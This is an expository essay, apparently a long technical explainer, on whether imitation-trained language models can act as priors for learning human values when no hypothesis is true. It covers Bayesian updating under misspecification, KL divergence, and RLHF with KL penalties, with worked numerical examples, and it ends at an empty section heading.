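# Can imitation-trained models serve as priors for learning human values when no hypothesis is true?

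## Priors, imitation training and what it means for no hypothesis to be true

Value learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour, judgements or statements. Researchers in artificial intelligence took it up because goals written by hand often go wrong, and even a small error can lead a system that pursues such a goal to bad results. The reference page *Value Learning* traces the idea to Daniel Dewey, who proposed in 2011 to give an artificial agent a pool of possible utility functions, each of which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. The agent also has a probability for each function, which it updates as it observes more, and it acts on the average over the pool, weighted by those probabilities. Ambitious value learning, as Shah defined it in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), aims at one explicit utility function that an agent could pursue more capably than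 people do, whereas an agent that copies people can at best match them.

A learner that infers human values from evidence needs a prior, which assigns a starting probability to each hypothesis about those values. A language model trained on human writing is an obvious place to look for one, since that writing is full of people choosing, praising and complaining. The usual guarantees for such learners assume that one of the hypotheses is true, which is doubtful for human values. Whether a language model can still supply a good prior when no hypothesis is true depends on statistical theory, on how developers build these models, and on what "prior" means.

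### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule tells a learner how to reweight its hypotheses after seeing data. For each hypothesis h:

P(h | data) = P(h) × P(data | h) ÷ [the sum of P(h′) × P(data | h′) over every hypothesis h′]

P(h) is the prior, the weight on h before seeing the data. P(data | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if h were true. The left side is the posterior.

Suppose a traveller chooses each morning between a cheap slow train and an expensive fast one. A learner assigns a prior of 0.8 to the hypothesis that she cares mostly about money and 0.2 to the hypothesis that she cares mostly about time. She would take the fast train on 10% of mornings under the money hypothesis and on 80% under the time hypothesis. On the first morning, she takes the fast train. Multiplying each prior by the probability of that choice gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for money and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for time.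 Dividing each product by their sum gives posteriors of one third for money and two thirds for time. If she takes the fast train again the next day, the posterior for time rises to 94%.

Now suppose that she really wants a table to work at, and that only the fast train has tables. The learner's hypothesis class, the set of all hypotheses to which it can give nonzero probability, contains none about tables. The division in the formula makes the weights add up to one whatever the data, so the hypotheses about money and time still share all the probability. On the day the operator runs the fast train without tables, she takes the slow one, and the learner counts this as evidence that she wants to save money. More observations won't correct the error, because a hypothesis that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight.

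### Pretraining as imitation

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters to lower its log loss on a very large body of human text. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. It is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.6 for 0.01, and infinite for zero. The resulting model, before any training on feedback, predicts what people write and is called an imitation-trained model, or base model.

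Log loss has a close tie to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts data drawn from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = the sum over x of p(x) × log [p(x) ÷ q(x)]

A model's average log loss on human text equals the entropy of the text plus KL(human ‖ model). Training cannot change the entropy, so it lowers the loss only by lowering the divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe supervised training as minimising the divergence from the training data to the model.

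The order of the two arguments matters. KL(human ‖ model) weights each output by how often people produce it. It therefore penalizes a model heavily for giving too little probability to things people do, but only slightly for giving some probability to things they never do. If a model matches human behavior except that it gives 1% probability to an action people never choose, KL(human ‖ model) is about 0.01, which looks like excellent imitation, but KL(model ‖ human) is infinite. It is infinite only because people never choose the action. If they chose it once in a billion times, the reverse divergence would be about 0.15, still fifteen times the forward one.

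Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, use a two-outcome case like this one to show that a policy (a rule that gives a probability to each possible action) can be close in KL to a model that is itself close to humans, yet be far from humans. In their example, a new policy copies the model exactly, so its distance from the model is zero. The model passes as a near-perfect imitation of people because KL(human ‖ model) is small, but the new policy's KL from humans is infinite. Cohen and colleagues point out that imitation training can typically achieve only a small KL(human ‖ model), which does not guarantee that KL(model ‖ human) is small.

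### Training on feedback

Human text contains insults, prejudice and falsehood, and a good imitator reproduces them. Developers therefore usually train the base model further on human judgements. In the recipe that Korbak and colleagues analyse, annotators see two outputs for the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any output a single score r. The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula:

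P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The reward model predicts an even split when two outputs have equal scores. When the scores differ by 1, it predicts that 73% of verdicts will favour the higher-scoring output, and when they differ by 2, it predicts 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training again minimises log loss, but on the annotators' verdicts, so the reward model also learns by imitation, of judgements instead of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of comparisons, one of about 77,000 pairs and another of about 850,000.

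Bradley-Terry is the two-option case of Boltzmann-rational choice, a model in which a person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), where β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows mistakes become rare. The Bradley-Terry formula has no separate β, so the scale of the scores determines how random the choices are.

Once they have a reward model, developers train the language model, now called the policy, to produce outputs that score well. They seldom train it on the score alone. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) treats as standard an objective equal to the expected reward minus λ × KL(policy ‖ base model), where the coefficient λ controls the penalty for moving away from the base model. The model being trained comes first in this divergence, whereas in pretraining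 it comes second.

### Closed, complete and open

A model class is well specified if one of its members generated the data, and misspecified if none did. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, distinguishes misspecification from a bad prior. In models with finitely many parameters, the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate, but more data generally do not reduce misspecification. Jewson adds that even some very complex models may be misspecified, so using a larger class is not a sure remedy.

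Statisticians divide the possibilities more finely, with terms that José Bernardo and Adrian Smith introduced in a textbook of 1994. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, restate them for a list of candidate models, 𝓜:

| Setting | Is the true model on the list? | What the analyst can do with the true model |
|---|---|---|
| 𝓜-closed | Yes, though nobody knows which it is | Find it by updating on data |
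| 𝓜-complete | No | Conceive of it, but use the listed models because they are easier to compute or explain |
| 𝓜-open | No | Not write it down, for lack of time, expertise or computing power |

An engineer who believes the full equations of fluid flow but compares three approximations that are faster to compute is in the 𝓜-complete setting. Yao and colleagues note that in both settings where no listed model is true, ordinary Bayesian averaging eventually puts all its weight on the listed model closest to the truth in KL divergence.

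Writers use these terms more loosely than the table suggests. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, reserve 𝓜-open for problems where nobody can conceive of a true model, so that it would be wrong to assume one exists. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) gives as an example the complete works of Shakespeare, treated as a sequence of letters, because no analysis of them, however sophisticated, would enable anyone to generate a 155th sonnet. According to *Online Prediction For Streaming Observational Data* (2025), two analysts may reasonably disagree about whether a problem is 𝓜-open or only 𝓜-complete. From here on, "𝓜-open" has Bernardo and Smith's meaning, and "strongly 𝓜-open" refers to Le and Clarke's stricter setting.

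The difference affects what a theorem can establish. Calling a hypothesis "closest to the truth" makes sense only if there is a truth. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) states that an argument about what happens as data grow without limit has to assume some process that generates the data, so the paper works in the 𝓜-complete setting.

The prior also becomes harder to interpret. A weight of 0.8 on the money hypothesis normally means that the learner thinks it 80% likely to be true, but it can't mean that if the learner knows every hypothesis on the list is false. Le and Clarke say the prior's status is then unclear, and suggest treating the weights as a kind of pseudo-belief: the weight one would give in advance to each model, viewed as an action for predicting the data. This works well enough for forecasting, but a value learner also intends to act on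 the utility functions it has weighted.

### Why a class of value hypotheses may have no true member

The traveller's table is a case of a missing feature. Designers choose which aspects of the world a utility function can depend on, and people may care about something outside the list. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about optimising a function of only some of the features people care about. When resources are limited, the outcome can, in plausible settings, be arbitrarily bad according to a utility function that includes all of them. The optimiser can score higher by taking resources from whatever its objective leaves out.

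A hypothesis class can also fail because it has the wrong model of how people choose. A utility function predicts behaviour only when combined with a rule that connects values to choices, so each hypothesis is a pair of the two. If the rule is wrong, every hypothesis in the class is false, even one that contains the right utility function. Suppose the traveller, when tired, takes whichever train the station screen lists first. Boltzmann-rational choice depends only on the values of the two trains, so no utility function over trains can reproduce her habit at any β.

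The discussion under Shah's post makes this point about the ambitious project in particular. To do better than people, a system needs an account of their mistakes, which somebody has to build in. One suggestion there amounts to treating everything people do as possibly mistaken except what they say about how they want their lives to go. This is more plausible than most such rules, but it could still be wrong. For example, people might ask not to be manipulated when they would have been better off letting the system argue with them about what they care about.

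Most radically, people's values may not be settled enough for any hypothesis about them to be true. Participants in the same discussion suspect that a person's life goals, even those reached by careful reflection, may depend on which convincing moral arguments they happen to hear. Others doubt that the effect is so large. One participant hopes that his considered values would still cluster around what he finds most important now. Another defends the idea of a true utility function by pointing out that anyone who could rank all possible courses of action could construct a function that favours the best one. That defence works only if the ranking exists, which is more or less what the sceptics question.

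Disagreement among annotators is less direct evidence that no hypothesis is true than it may seem. Korbak and colleagues report that annotators agreed 68% of the time in one well-known study and 72% in another, and argue that such diversity makes the notion of a ground truth for the reward model problematic. But two annotators with the same reward function, each picking the better output with probability 0.8, would also agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The raw rate can't distinguish careless annotators from annotators who want different things, and neither case implies that any one person's values are unsettled.

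Statisticians would call the problem 𝓜-complete if somebody can name the missing feature but not measure it, and 𝓜-open if nobody has thought of it. Unsettled values come nearest to the strongly 𝓜-open setting, but people with unsettled values still make choices, and those choices may have stable frequencies. If they do, one of the learner's hypotheses can be closest to what people do, even if there is no fact about what they want.

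### Three meanings of "prior"

Researchers who call a pretrained model a prior may mean that it is a distribution over outputs. In Korbak and colleagues' account, the base model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the policy after training approximates the posterior. This prior assigns probability to pieces of text. A piece of text is not a claim about anyone's values, so it makes little sense to ask which one is true. Misspecification here means that the target distribution fails to capture what people prefer. Cohen and colleagues use a related version in which the candidates are policies. Their idealised imitator is a weighted mixture of computer programs, each of which is a guess at how the people it imitates act.

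In a looser sense, the prior is an initialisation. Developers typically build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and training it further on comparisons. They don't assign a probability to each possible reward function, but many functions fit the comparisons about equally well, and the starting point influences which one training reaches. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The hypothesis class here is the set of reward functions that the network can represent, and the "prior" is a bias within that set that nobody chose explicitly.

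A pretrained model can also supply judgements about which reading of human behaviour is plausible. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) illustrates such a scheme with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, so "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "many white pixels in the bottom half" explain the labels equally well, but people find the first far more plausible. The scheme trains one model to imitate people's judgements of how plausible a set of written instructions is, and another to imitate their judgements of how likely each label is if the instructions are right. It then searches for the instructions that maximise log prior plus log likelihood, as in Bayes' rule, with the imitated judgements supplying both terms.

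In the traveller example, a model used as a prior would assign a higher probability to "she wants a table" than to "she prefers trains with even numbers" before it had any data on her choices. The hypotheses are now statements that people can read and assess, and the class can be far richer than a list of two, but it may still contain no true hypothesis. Barnes says the biggest problem with written hypotheses is that some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to put into words with reasonable efficiency. Knowledge of what people want may be one of those kinds.

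## What Bayesian updating does when every hypothesis is false

Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied where a learner's posterior ends up when all its hypotheses are false. People who disagree about pretrained priors for human values can agree on most of these results.

### Why the closest hypothesis wins

Take two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for both, so it cancels when the learner divides one posterior by the other. In logarithms:

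log [P(h₁ | data) ÷ P(h₂ | data)] = log [P(h₁) ÷ P(h₂)] + the sum over observations x of log [P(x | h₁) ÷ P(x | h₂)]

The prior sets the initial log odds of h₁ against h₂, and each observation adds a log likelihood ratio. If the observations come independently from a single process p, the average of these ratios approaches KL(p ‖ h₂) − KL(p ‖ h₁), so after n observations the log odds have moved by about n times that difference. The odds therefore grow exponentially with n in favor of whichever hypothesis has the smaller divergence from p, even if both hypotheses are false.

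The data distribution is the first argument of this divergence, as it is in the one pretraining minimises, so Bayesian updating and pretraining favour the closest fit by the same measure.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a set, the "asymptotic carrier", which depends on the model, the hypotheses the prior allows and the process that generates the data. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but may contain several values if it is incorrect, and Berk gave an example of the incorrect case in which the posterior never converges. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point, again without assuming a correct model. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional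 Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to models that finitely many parameters cannot describe. There too, the posterior gathers near the points in the prior's support that minimise the KL divergence.

These results hold under regularity conditions. For a finite number of parameters, the standard conditions are independent observations, a single closest point, a likelihood that varies smoothly around that point, a prior that gives the neighbourhood some weight, and the ability to distinguish the closest point from distant ones with enough data. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) drops the technical smoothness assumptions when the log-likelihood and the log prior are both concave, which roughly means that each has a single peak. Large neural networks don't meet even these relaxed conditions. Many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function,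 so the closest point is not unique, and the log-likelihood is not concave.

### Intervals with the wrong width

A Bayesian learner also reports its uncertainty, often as a 95% credible interval, a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. With a well-specified class and plenty of data, such an interval is trustworthy because, if many learners each computed one from a fresh dataset, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This follows from the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, which shows that the posterior approaches a bell curve centred on the best-fitting parameter, with a width that matches how much that estimate varies between datasets.

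Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that when the model is false, the posterior still approaches a bell curve centred on an estimate of the KL-closest parameter. However, the curve's width generally doesn't match the actual scatter of the estimate, as it would if the model were true. The width comes from the curvature of the KL divergence around that parameter, while the scatter also depends on how noisy the data really are.

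In one example, every hypothesis is a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1, while the data have variance σ². After n observations, the learner's 95% interval extends 1.96 ÷ √n on either side of the sample average, but it would have to extend 1.96 × σ ÷ √n to contain the true mean 95% of the time. If σ is 3, the interval contains the true mean only about 49% of the time, and if σ is one third, it almost always does. Both widths shrink at the same rate as n grows, so more data doesn't change these percentages. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for hierarchical models, where credible sets can be overconfident or too cautious depending on the true distribution.

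Even an interval of the right width covers only the parameter in the class that is closest to the truth. It doesn't measure how far that parameter is from the truth.

### An example: candid replies

Suppose a developer records whether people approve of an assistant's candid replies. In context A, where people want a contract checked, they approve with probability 0.9. In context B, where they share a poem they have just written, they approve with probability 0.3. The learner's three hypotheses are that the approval rate is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 in every context. All three are false because the true rate depends on context.

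The table gives the average log loss per verdict, in nats (units based on natural logarithms), for two ways of collecting the feedback. The last row gives the loss from predicting with people's actual verdict probabilities. Subtracting it from any other row gives that hypothesis's KL divergence.

| Hypothesis | Half the feedback from A (mean approval 0.6) | 90% of the feedback from A (mean approval 0.84) |
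|---|---|---|
| 0.2 everywhere | 1.055 | 1.388 |
| 0.5 everywhere | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 everywhere | 0.778 | 0.445 |
| 0.9 in A, 0.3 in B (not in the class) | 0.468 | 0.354 |

With an even split, 0.5 has the lowest loss of the three. Each approval multiplies the odds of 0.8 against 0.5 by 1.6, and each disapproval multiplies them by 0.4. Since people approve 60% of the time, 0.5 gains on average:

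0.6 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.085 nats per verdict

After 100 verdicts that comes to about 8.45 nats, or odds of 4,700 to 1. If the learner had started with a prior of 1,000 to 1 in favour of 0.8, the evidence would have overturned it after about 82 verdicts.

The learner is now nearly certain of a rate that is far too low for contracts and too high for poems. More verdicts of the same kind will only make it more certain. Expanding the class from three rates to every rate from 0 to 1 wouldn't help much if the rate still couldn't depend on context. The posterior would gather around 0.6, and after 10,000 verdicts its 95% interval would run from about 0.59 to 0.61, although people don't approve at that rate in either context.

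If 90% of the feedback instead comes from A, perhaps because contract-checkers are more willing to leave ratings, mean approval rises to 0.84. The 0.8 hypothesis then gains about 0.25 nats per verdict over the 0.5 hypothesis, and after 100 verdicts the odds in its favour are about 60 billion to 1. The learner now predicts that people will approve of candour about poems 80% of the time, when they actually approve 30% of the time.

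By the learner's own measure, this is the better fit. The winner's divergence from the truth is 0.091 nats, compared with 0.225 under the even split, because the context where it fails has become rare. The human values and the hypothesis class are the same in both columns, but the winner switches from 0.5 to 0.8 once about 60% of the feedback comes from A. When every hypothesis is false, where the feedback is collected partly determines which hypothesis the learner ends up believing. A true hypothesis would have had the lowest average loss under either mixture.

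### What is left for the prior to decide

A hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the data, and excluding it also changes where the posterior weight goes. If the learner had ruled out 0.5 in advance, its posterior under the even split would have concentrated on 0.8, the closer of the two remaining hypotheses.

Giving the true hypothesis a very low prior does this learner far less harm than giving it a prior of zero, because evidence can raise a low prior but not a zero one. Suppose the developer adds the true hypothesis, 0.9 in A and 0.3 in B, with prior odds of a million to one against it relative to 0.5. With verdicts split evenly between A and B, it gains an average of 0.225 nats per verdict on 0.5, so it draws level after about 61 verdicts.

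In general, the number of observations needed to overturn a prior is about the logarithm of the prior odds divided by the average gain per observation. Because of the logarithm, even extreme odds are overturned fairly quickly if the gain is reasonable. Raising the prior odds in favour of 0.8 from a thousand to one to a million to one only doubles the number of verdicts needed, from 82 to 164. A small gain is more of a problem. If 58% of the feedback came from A, 0.5 would still be the closest hypothesis, but it would gain only 0.018 nats per verdict. Offsetting prior odds of 1,000 to 1 would then take about 380 verdicts on average, and by that point chance variation in the verdicts would typically have moved the odds by more than the prior had.

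Luck matters even in the easier case. If a coin toss decides whether each verdict comes from A or B, about 9% of learners who start with equal priors will still favour 0.8 over 0.5 after 100 verdicts. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) examines a version with only two hypotheses, 0.2 and 0.8. When the true rate is 0.6, the worse hypothesis, 0.2, has about a 10% chance of being level or ahead after 50 observations. If the true rate were 0.8, this would almost never happen.

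When the true rate is 0.5, the two hypotheses are equally bad. A sensible learner would stay undecided, but Bayesian updating can become almost certain of one hypothesis and later almost certain of the other. Each approval multiplies the odds by 4 and each disapproval divides them by 4, so ten more approvals than disapprovals in 100 verdicts gives odds of about a million to one. The chance of a gap at least that large, in either direction, is better than one in three. Grünwald and van Ommen mention a conjecture that this effect explains why Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees are often overconfident.

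Another kind of tie arises when two hypotheses give the same probability to every piece of feedback the learner receives. Their likelihood ratio is then always 1, so their posterior ratio stays equal to their prior ratio. Suppose all the feedback comes from context A, and the learner is comparing "0.9 everywhere" with "0.9 in A, 0.3 in B". If it initially favours the first by 20 to 1, it will still favour it by 20 to 1 after a million pieces of feedback. The prior alone decides what this learner expects in context B, where people show their poems.

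Verdicts from B would break the tie. Each would count against "0.9 everywhere" by about 1.03 nats on average, so about three would be enough to overturn the 20 to 1 odds. But this only works if someone can collect feedback in B. For a value learner, B might be a situation that has never occurred, or one in which people can't judge what they are looking at. A prior from a pretrained model would have its most lasting influence in those situations, because there is no evidence to correct it.

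### When the posterior stays away from the closest hypothesis

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017), the shorter journal version of their 2014 paper, presents evidence that ordinary updating can take a very long time to settle on the closest hypothesis, and may never do so, even in linear regression, one of the most common problems in statistics. In the cases discussed so far, updating seemed slow at worst, and enough feedback led it to the closest hypothesis.

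The problem is linear regression, which predicts a quantity Y from other quantities X₁, X₂ and so on, called covariates. A linear model multiplies each covariate by a coefficient, adds up the results and allows for random noise. Grünwald and van Ommen used 51 nested models, numbered 0 to 50, where model p uses the first p covariates. Their prior favoured smaller models, but a uniform prior gave indistinguishable results. Every model assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

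That assumption was false for their data, which were heteroskedastic, meaning that the amount of noise varied with the covariates. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On tails, they drew all the covariates at random and set Y to 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) plus noise with variance 1/20. On heads, they set every covariate and Y to zero. The data had no outliers, and the "easy" points at zero lie exactly on the line the learner should find.

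The class also contains an excellent false hypothesis. It uses four covariates with the correct coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average of 1/20 and 0. It is the member of the class closest to the true distribution in KL divergence. It also makes the best possible predictions under squared error (the square of the difference between the predicted and the actual Y), and its noise variance equals its average squared error. Ideally, the posterior would concentrate on this hypothesis.

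In the experiments, averaged over 30 runs, the posterior moved instead towards models with more and more covariates. Up to about 100 data points, its squared error averaged about three times that of the best model. It also predicted smaller errors than it made. With the easy points removed and the noise variance set to 1/40 everywhere, the class was well specified, and the same procedure performed very well.

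The posterior did eventually recover, but it needed far more data to reach the same accuracy when the class allowed up to 100 covariates instead of 50. In the well-specified case, the extra covariates made almost no difference. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with an unlimited number of covariates the posterior would never recover. They acknowledge that they have not proved this, since a computer can only try finite classes and finite samples, but they point to an earlier proof of such a failure in a related but more artificial classification problem.

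These results do not contradict the theorems of Berk or of Kleijn and van der Vaart, which hold only under certain conditions. Grünwald and van Ommen checked one of the weakest known conditions for convergence under misspecification and found that their set-up violates it. They criticize what they call "folk wisdom", the habit of citing the conclusion without the conditions. The finite classes, where updating did recover, show a separate limitation. A theorem about what happens as data grow without limit need not establish how much data is enough.

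The result casts doubt on using a richer hypothesis class to fix misspecification. Extra hypotheses do little or no harm when a simple one is true, but when even the best simple one is false, they give the posterior more ways to go wrong. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, this can happen even if the best hypothesis starts with most, but not all, of the prior weight.

### How bad hypotheses make a good forecast

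Bayesian forecasts come with a guarantee that seems to rule out this failure. The learner forecasts by averaging its hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the current posterior. For any hypothesis h in a finite class, this average gives the whole dataset a probability of at least P(h) × P(data | h), so its total log loss exceeds that of h by at most log [1 ÷ P(h)]. With three equally likely hypotheses about candour, the excess over the best of them is at most ln 3, about 1.1 nats, however many verdicts come in and whatever people do. Grünwald and van Ommen use a more general bound, which goes back to Andrew Barron. In their regression problem, it keeps the average excess over n data points to the order of (log n) ÷ n.

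Even if the forecasts have to be nearly as good as those of the best hypothesis, the posterior need not be close to that hypothesis, because an average of hypotheses may be unlike any of them. In the candid-replies example with an even split, two thirds of the weight on 0.5 and one third on 0.8 would give a forecast of 0.6, which is the mean approval rate but is not predicted by any hypothesis in the class. This mixture doesn't last, since nearly all the weight ends up on 0.5. In the regression problem, there are so many hypotheses that the posterior can remain a good mixture of bad ones for a long time.

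A simpler version of the experiment shows the mechanism. The single input, X, ranges from −1 to 1. Half the points are exactly at X = 0, Y = 0, and the others scatter around Y = 0 across the whole range. The best model in the class is a flat line at zero, but early on the posterior favours wiggly curves that fit the sample closely and so have a lower estimated noise level than the flat line. These curves agree near X = 0, where half the data lie, and diverge elsewhere. Averaging them therefore gives predictions with very little spread at X = 0 and more further out. The real noise has the same pattern, which no single model in the class can reproduce.

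The mixture has a much lower log loss than the flat line at the easy points. At the other points its log loss is higher, because its curves are in the wrong place, but the difference is smaller. Each kind of point occurs half the time, so the mixture has the lower log loss overall, even though it predicts Y badly almost everywhere except at zero. If an individual model in this class has close to the best log loss, it also has close to the best squared error, but this does not hold for mixtures.

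Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" when some mixture of hypotheses is closer to the truth than the best single hypothesis, and "benign" otherwise. Only bad misspecification can keep the posterior away from the closest hypothesis in this way. Misspecification is always benign when the class contains all mixtures of its members, but for ordinary regression such a class would have to allow noise of almost any shape, which they consider impractical.

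They also found a warning sign that the prior or the class is wrong. If both were right, the chance that the mixture would beat the true hypothesis by K nats or more would be at most e^(−K). In one run of the main experiment, the mixture was more than 30 nats ahead of the best model after about 90 data points. Under the learner's own assumptions, the chance of that is at most one in ten trillion. The learner could not have noticed this from its forecasts alone, which were better than its assumptions gave it reason to expect.

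The authors admit they chose their data "evilly", but the effect persists, at a smaller scale, when the easy points also have a little noise. One widely recommended prior on the coefficients worked well when half the points were easy but failed badly when that share rose a bit further. They also cite preliminary work by Rianne de Heide, who found the same overfitting in records of daily maximum temperatures in Seattle and of air pollution in London. In their own experiments, giving the data less weight in Bayes' rule, with a learning rate well below 1, largely fixed the problem.

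Grünwald and van Ommen consider ordinary Bayesian updating adequate for anyone who needs only forecasts with a low log loss. A value learner also has to choose actions, and it does so using the utility functions to which its posterior gives weight. A mixture of those functions could predict people's verdicts very well even if each function were badly wrong about what people want.

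## The view that a pretrained model is already a usable prior

When feedback can't separate two hypotheses, the prior determines which one is favored. The most optimistic view of imitation training is that a base model is already a suitable prior, because it predicts what people have written, and they have written about far more situations than any annotator will judge.

### From a penalty to a posterior

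The standard recipe for training on feedback maximises the expected reward minus λ × KL(policy ‖ base model). Korbak and colleagues, who treat the base model as the prior, show that the best possible policy is:

π*(x) = base(x) × exp(r(x) ÷ λ) ÷ Z

Here base(x) is the base model's probability for output x, r(x) is the reward, and Z is the sum of base(x) × exp(r(x) ÷ λ) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

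The proof is short. The KL divergence is the average of log [π(x) ÷ base(x)] over the policy's outputs, so the objective is the average of:

r(x) − λ × log [π(x) ÷ base(x)]

Since r(x) equals λ × log exp(r(x) ÷ λ), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−λ × log [π(x) ÷ (base(x) × exp(r(x) ÷ λ))]

The product in the inner brackets equals Z × π*(x), so averaging gives:

objective = λ × log Z − λ × KL(π ‖ π*)

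Training can't change the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to check a contract, and only three replies are possible. The table shows the best policy for each of four values of λ.

| Reply | Base model | Reward | λ = 10 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
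| Vague reassurance | 70% | 0 | 67.5% | 40.0% | 13.3% | under 0.01% |
| Names one risky clause | 25% | 1 | 26.6% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 0.02% |
| Names every risky clause | 5% | 2 | 5.9% | 21.1% | 51.7% | 99.98% |

At λ = 1, the best policy has an average reward of 0.81 and a penalty of 0.25, for a total of 0.56. Keeping the base model unchanged would give a total of 0.35. Always naming every risky clause would give the full reward of 2 but a penalty of 3, for a total of −1.

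For any two outputs, the policy's log odds equal the base model's log odds plus the difference in reward divided by λ. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the summed log likelihood ratios in place of the difference in reward, so 1/λ acts as a learning rate. Korbak and colleagues make the correspondence exact by defining an event, "this output is optimal", whose probability given output x is exp(r(x)). The rewards must then be zero or negative. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example achieves this without changing the policy. At λ = 1, the likelihoods are then 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and conditioning the base model on the event gives the percentages in the λ = 1 column. If r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, the result is the base model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

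A neural network may be unable to represent this posterior exactly. Training then looks for the network with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*), which is variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior by optimisation. Korbak and colleagues value this account partly because it distinguishes a target that fails to capture what people prefer from training that fails to reach the target.

### Why reward alone collapses onto one output

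Without the penalty, the objective is the average reward. Any probability on a reply that earns 0 or 1 lowers that average, so the best policy always names every risky clause. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and stress that it would occur even with a perfect reward function and a perfect search for good outputs, because the objective doesn't reward variety. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, story generation and code in which training on reward made outputs less fluent or less varied.

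They also argue that the divergence matters more than reward maximisation. Generative Distributional Control minimises a KL divergence to a target distribution, with the arguments in the opposite order, and is not equivalent to maximising any reward. It still achieves comparable results, whereas maximising reward without a divergence causes collapse.

A critic in an online discussion of the paper asked what is wrong with always giving the best answer. The critic argued that developers who want ten different answers can reward variety, and that staying close to web text is an odd way to get it. This objection seems right for a system that only has to act well, since the best action is rarely a random one. But it assumes that developers can write down or learn a reward that deserves to be maximised.

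### What the base model saves the reward model

In reply, Korbak questioned the assumption, suggesting that human text may already be roughly in line with what people want, so developers need only adjust a model trained on it. The prior would then supply part of the specification of what people want. Learning the adjustment should be easier than learning good behaviour from scratch, because the reward model has to be right only about text that resembles human text. Korbak added that a Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly anyway.

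The argument has some force when every hypothesis about values is false, because the prior over outputs can supply a distinction that the reward model can't express. Suppose a reward model, like the learner described earlier, can't make approval of candour depend on context, and gives candid replies one extra point everywhere. The base model has learned from human text to be candid about contracts 40% of the time and about a friend's poem 5% of the time. At λ = 1, the trained policy is candid about contracts 64% of the time and about poems 12.5% of the time.

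The protection is weaker when λ is small. At λ = 0.25, the same policy is candid about poems 74% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to strange outputs that a reward model overrates. If such outputs have a total base probability of one in a million and are overrated by 5 points, their probability is about 0.015% at λ = 1 but more than 99% at λ = 0.25. The base model can offset an error only while the error divided by λ is smaller than the log of the odds against the output. Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL penalty becomes unreliable when the base model is a Bayesian imitator and the optimiser is capable enough.

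Another participant in the discussion defended the penalty, arguing that people may never be able to give good feedback on tasks as hard as "say what is true". If so, staying close to existing text limits the damage from bad feedback. The two sides disagree mainly about how good reward models can become.

In practice, training only approximates the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance from the base model, but not the true reward. Stopping training early can have a similar effect. Hubinger and colleagues don't think the theorem applies exactly to early stopping, but they consider the theorem a reasonable guide. They also note that trained models often favor a few outputs over others that are equally good, which the best policy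 in the formula would not do.

Korbak and colleagues report that expected reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, which they can't yet explain. The formula produces this relation if rewards are normally distributed over the base model's outputs and training passes through the best policies for ever smaller values of λ. Real training may not meet either condition.

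### Moral judgements without human labels

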